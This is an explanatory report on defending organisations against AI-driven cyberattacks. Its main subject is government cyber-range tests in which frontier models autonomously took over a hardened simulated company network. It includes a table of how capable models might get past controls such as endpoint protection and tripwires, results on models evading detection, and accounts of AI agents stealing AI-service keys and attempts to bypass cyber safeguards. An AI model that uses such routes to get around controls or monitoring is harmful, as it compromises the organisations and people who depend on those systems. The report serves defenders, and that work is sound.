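Ransomware groups now deliberately attack the means of recovery. Kutscher reports that they delete backups from cloud storage and encrypt the systems that each run many virtual computers. This is another reason to keep backups out of reach of the company's ordinary accounts. An organisation should also time a full restoration, because a backup that takes three weeks to restore is little help to a business that can survive only one week without its systems.

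### Three months without outside connections

Australia asks operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to prepare for a much longer disruption. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages them to develop the ability to isolate vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* explains that the isolation target is for a crisis or conflict, so operators don't have to disconnect now. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* cites geopolitical instability as well as AI as reasons to prepare.

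More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, in Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026). An operator begins by listing the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service and the customers who depend on it most, such as hospitals. It then finds every connection to those systems and builds points where staff can cut them. The guidance gives an example plan for an invented electricity company, which cuts connections in this order as the threat grows:

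1. Remote workers lose access to the control systems.
2. Staff on site lose remote access too.
3. The company cuts all links between the control systems and its other networks.
4. It cuts less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates the control systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. Acting in stages lets it reduce the risk early without cutting every useful connection at once.

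Hidden dependencies are the main practical problem in isolating systems. Control systems may rely on the office network for sign-in, backups or the correct time, and could fail hours after staff disconnect them. The directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only one may miss dependencies they share. It also advises keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan and checking throughout the isolation that no connection has reappeared.

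Isolation is also hard to maintain. Staff have to do by hand what connected systems did automatically, and in a national crisis many operators will compete for the same engineers, fuel and chemicals. An isolated system can't download patches, so staff need a safe way to bring them in. Operators with widely scattered sites may not be able to isolate each one physically. The directorate advises them to treat any telephone company's network as hostile and use separate devices to encrypt everything they send across it.

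An ordinary business has little reason to prepare for three months, but it can use the same method for a shorter period. A factory could disconnect its machines from the office network for an afternoon and see what stops working. If the Monterrey water utility had built and tested a way to do this, staff could have cut the attacker's route to the industrial server as soon as they noticed the intrusion, without shutting down the water supply.

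## Do the basics still hold against the most capable models?

The basics still stop much of what attackers attempt today, but they may not protect an unwatched network from the most capable AI models. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strong security controls in every run they completed. Organisations therefore have more reason to remove systems and access they don't need, and to have someone ready to respond when a control fails.

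### The weaker networks came first

In AISI's earlier cyber ranges, experts arranged a chain of weaknesses for a model to find and exploit in order. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network. Another, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the model starts with some access to the network. AISI acknowledged in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

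In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress at that limit, so a higher one would probably have improved its results.

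In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that improvement could be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to do, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI notes that a model can become noticeably more capable without its developer releasing a new model.

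An organisation that keeps up its cyber hygiene shouldn't leave such an easy route open, so a defender could reasonably have dismissed these results. AISI's next range tested models on a network without an easy route.

### How the models took over Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted route for the models to find. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had separate Active Directory systems for the office, the administrators and the researchers. Its controls included a dedicated computer for administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that watches each computer for malicious activity.

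The models started with a computer connected to the network but no passwords. Their only instruction was to gain control of the research systems by recovering the main administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
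| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would complete the range.

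The models had to do original research to get in. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This matters to defenders because many controls block routes that attackers are known to use, and these models could look for others.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones. Sol never completed Zero Energy, which suggests that Zero Energy's stronger design stopped it, through either the controls or the lack of a planted route. Neither stopped GPT-6 Astra, so an organisation can lose this kind of protection when a developer releases its next model.

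Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model with a 78% chance of success in each run would complete all 12 about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Results on other networks are even less certain, because every run took place on the same one. If that network had a weakness that suited the models, it could have helped them in every run.

### The missing security team

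Zero Energy had at least one unintended weakness. An error in its router's configuration let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside.

The router error is also realistic. Specialists worked on this small network for five months, and it still had the error. A large organisation that has added exceptions to its rules for years probably has more errors like it.

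The test differed from a real attack in several other ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- The network had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.

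Some of these differences made the attack easier, but the last may have made it harder, because old systems and busy staff give attackers more opportunities. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks Zero Energy may have been more secure than many real company networks, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves.

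The lack of a security team is probably the most important limitation. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, which could have given a good team time to notice and disconnect the attacker. Haigh says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade such a team. AISI also did not test whether a team would have caught one. A useful next test would put experienced defenders on the same network and measure how often they stopped the model. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between the range's networks and to test models starting from both outside and inside.

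The security company Irregular also found a large improvement, using different tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for Astra on "Hard" attacks against real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level, "Elite". Irregular also set 22 shorter tasks, including some on evading detection, and Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. Evading detection in a short exercise is easier than staying hidden from a team of defenders for hours, but the result is a reason not to assume that the models would be easy to detect.

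### Controls that remove a route

Some controls remove something the attacker needs, while others delay attackers or catch those who make mistakes. Only the first kind is likely to hold up well as models get faster and make fewer errors.

| Control | Effect on an attacker | How a capable model might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down an unneeded service | Removes a route | Find another service that staff have forgotten |
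| Passkeys | Remove the fake sign-in page as a route | Steal a session token or exploit account recovery |
| Least privilege | Removes access that a stolen account would have given | Exploit a flaw that lifts the limits |
| Patching | Removes a known route | Find a flaw that has no patch |
| Endpoint protection | Catches tools and behaviour it recognises | Write new tools |
| Limits on repeated requests | Slow down guessing and searching | Wait, or spread the work across many accounts |
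| Tripwires | Reveal an intruder who touches them | Move more carefully |

A tripwire is something no legitimate user would touch, such as a fake password left in a file. The NCSC recommends tripwires as an early warning of AI agents and says they can also use up an agent's time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. They work well now partly because attackers' agents tend to act quickly rather than stealthily. They could become less effective if attackers instruct agents to be careful, but they are cheap and still worth having.

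Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues for "defensive minimalism". In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), he points out that AI agents make it practical to examine anybody's forgotten websites and old code. He therefore wants organisations to justify every feature, outside connection and long-lasting password, and to withdraw some services entirely.

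Zero Energy supports Roth's argument, because any service that remains could contain an undiscovered weakness. But an organisation can't remove every service, because staff and customers need access, so controls that only slow an attacker are still worthwhile if somebody uses the extra time. The FBI says some recent real intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The median on Zero Energy was 15 hours, which is not directly comparable but suggests strong controls could give a security team most of a day to respond.

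### Is "unchanged but urgent" good enough?

Government agencies mostly say that organisations should follow the existing advice much faster. Haigh acknowledges that his recommendations after the Zero Energy result were not new and says only the urgency has changed. CISA took a similar position on 30 November, after responding to numerous intrusions that used agentic offensive frameworks, tools that let an AI model run many stages of an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency as saying these frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

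The NCSC found that real attacks using such frameworks relied on easy opportunities, including default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. An organisation that fixes these problems will stop many current attacks.

However, CISA and the NCSC were describing attackers who mostly use cheap models. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated in one popular framework, ARTEX. Such attacks are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Zero Energy result is better evidence, and it suggests that an organisation could follow most of the advice and still lose control of its network if nobody responds to an intrusion.

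Richard Horne of the NCSC blames technology providers as well as their customers, because providers have failed to make their products secure by design, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A secure design prevents a whole kind of mistake, so customers don't have to install a separate fix for each instance. Fixing flaws one by one takes a great deal of work. After researchers found a group of flaws called PHP2Shell, the NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and early warnings to UK organisations.

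This argument is convincing, because AI may find flaws faster than staff can install fixes by hand. But better design mainly helps with new products, and many organisations will keep old ones for years. AI-generated code could also add new flaws, as Wu and colleagues' benchmark suggests. An organisation can favour suppliers with safer products, but it still has to protect the systems it already has.

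There is also a good case for giving less attention to dramatic tests and more to ordinary fraud. A small firm is far more likely to receive a fake invoice than to face a model that spends 15 hours researching its network. The UK government's survey and the insurer Resilience's claims support this. A firm that spent its budget on advanced monitoring but had no procedure for checking changes of bank details would have its priorities wrong.

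The fraud argument is right about what a small firm should do first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the tests. Past losses are weak evidence about a capability that appeared only months ago, and some defences, such as passkeys and well-protected backups, help against both ordinary fraudsters and advanced AI agents.

### Can defenders use the same models?

AISI has shown that an AI model's ability to attack can be useful for defence. Its engineers asked several models to look for configuration mistakes in AISI's research platform. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data by combining five steps. AISI says the search cost less than £150 in tokens, and that a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

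This supports the argument that defenders need AI that can attack, because a tool that only checked each setting separately might have missed how the five steps fitted together. Safeguards that stop criminals from using a model this way can also hinder defenders, so AI companies need a way to give trusted defenders more access. But AISI was an unusually capable user, with engineers who could tell whether the attack was real and knew how to fix the weaknesses it used. An ordinary company may receive a long list of findings and have nobody to deal with them.

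Letting AI change live systems is harder for defenders than for attackers. A criminal faces little consequence if their agent breaks things, but a defender's agent might shut down a hospital's booking system because of a false alarm. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC says this is why automated defence might struggle to keep pace with automated attack. The NCSC has published a framework for finding the lowest-risk actions to automate first, which are often those that advise a person. Chismon says researchers still need to find ways to prove that an apparently low-risk action is safe.

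However, advice to a person may arrive too late. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, cites the company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. He thinks defenders have to automate too, while people keep control of critical decisions. Narrow actions that staff can quickly reverse, such as ending one user's sessions, are a sensible place to start.

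The UK government has committed £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national system of defensive AI agents. It is also spending £70 million on a centre to find exposed and vulnerable systems. These projects could help organisations that can't afford such tools, but announcing funding doesn't show that the tools will work. Chismon warns organisations not to wait for them.

### The gap between large and small organisations

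Since at least May 2025, when it published *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, the NCSC has expected weaker organisations to fall behind. Large organisations can hire a security team and test their own systems with AI, but they also have more systems to protect. Zero Energy resembled a large organisation's internal network more than a small firm's office.

A small firm that uses cloud email and a few online services may have no internal network worth attacking. It can therefore close many routes of attack cheaply by using passkeys and deleting old accounts, but it then depends on its suppliers' security. The FBI describes an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that gave intruders access to more than 2,250 of those customers' own clients. Small firms can do little to prevent such attacks, but they can keep a separate copy of their most important data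 with a different provider.

The UK government now offers small and medium-sized businesses a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification, which cuts the price to between £80 and £125 plus VAT and saves a firm roughly £240 to £375. That saving is small compared with what DSIT estimates the smallest firms spend on average, including the cost of putting the controls in place. The discount may persuade some firms to start, but most will still need time or outside help.

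A business's exposure depends on more than its size. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, where security tends to be weaker. A medium-sized manufacturer with old machines and no security team could be in a worse position than a small accountancy firm that keeps everything in the cloud.

### What the NCSC expects by 2028

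The NCSC considers an AI-assisted ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028 "highly likely", or roughly 80 to 90% on the standard scale it uses. This forecast is less dramatic than it sounds, because it would come true even if AI played only a small part in the attack. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, Horne named China as the state best placed to use AI against such targets.

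The NCSC also expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. It called this "likely", a lower level of confidence, in a speech reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This second forecast is more useful to defenders because it identifies the systems they should replace or disconnect.

Both forecasts came before the Zero Energy results and may be too cautious. AISI knew more about these models than almost anyone outside the companies that built them, and it still expected the range to hold out longer. Búsqueda's *El modelo más avanzado de OpenAI vulneró en cinco horas la prueba* quotes AISI as seeing no sign that progress in AI's cyber capabilities will slow. But the models succeeded in a test, not a real attack, and criminals may be slow to adopt new methods while the old ones still work.

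### How much time is left to prepare?

The most capable models are mostly available only through their developers, who can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still got through, and attackers can also steal other people's access. Amazon found a campaign in which AI agents stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for further thefts.

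These protections are much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Nobody can ban these users, and skilled ones can remove the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If the same gap applied, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. Haigh uses a slightly narrower gap of four to six months and expects such models in 2027. He advises organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, because it is probably out of date.

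The estimated gap could be too short or too long. AISI measured it before open-weight models had matched the sudden improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its result was not a prediction of whether they would. On The Last Ones, the gap was about seven months, at the longer end of the range. But AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

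Cost will probably not limit attackers for long. A 100-million-token run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, the 73.1 million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra typically used on Zero Energy would cost less than a dollar. A more capable open model might cost more to run, but a criminal could still target many organisations at $50 per attempt.

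Four months is enough time to find exposed systems, introduce passkeys, test backups and decide who may disconnect a server at night, but not to replace a factory's control system or build a security team from nothing. Organisations with old systems should therefore take them offline or isolate them now, while they arrange the money and suppliers to replace them. Those without a security team could hire an outside company to watch their alerts, and should check that it has permission to disconnect machines as well as report problems.
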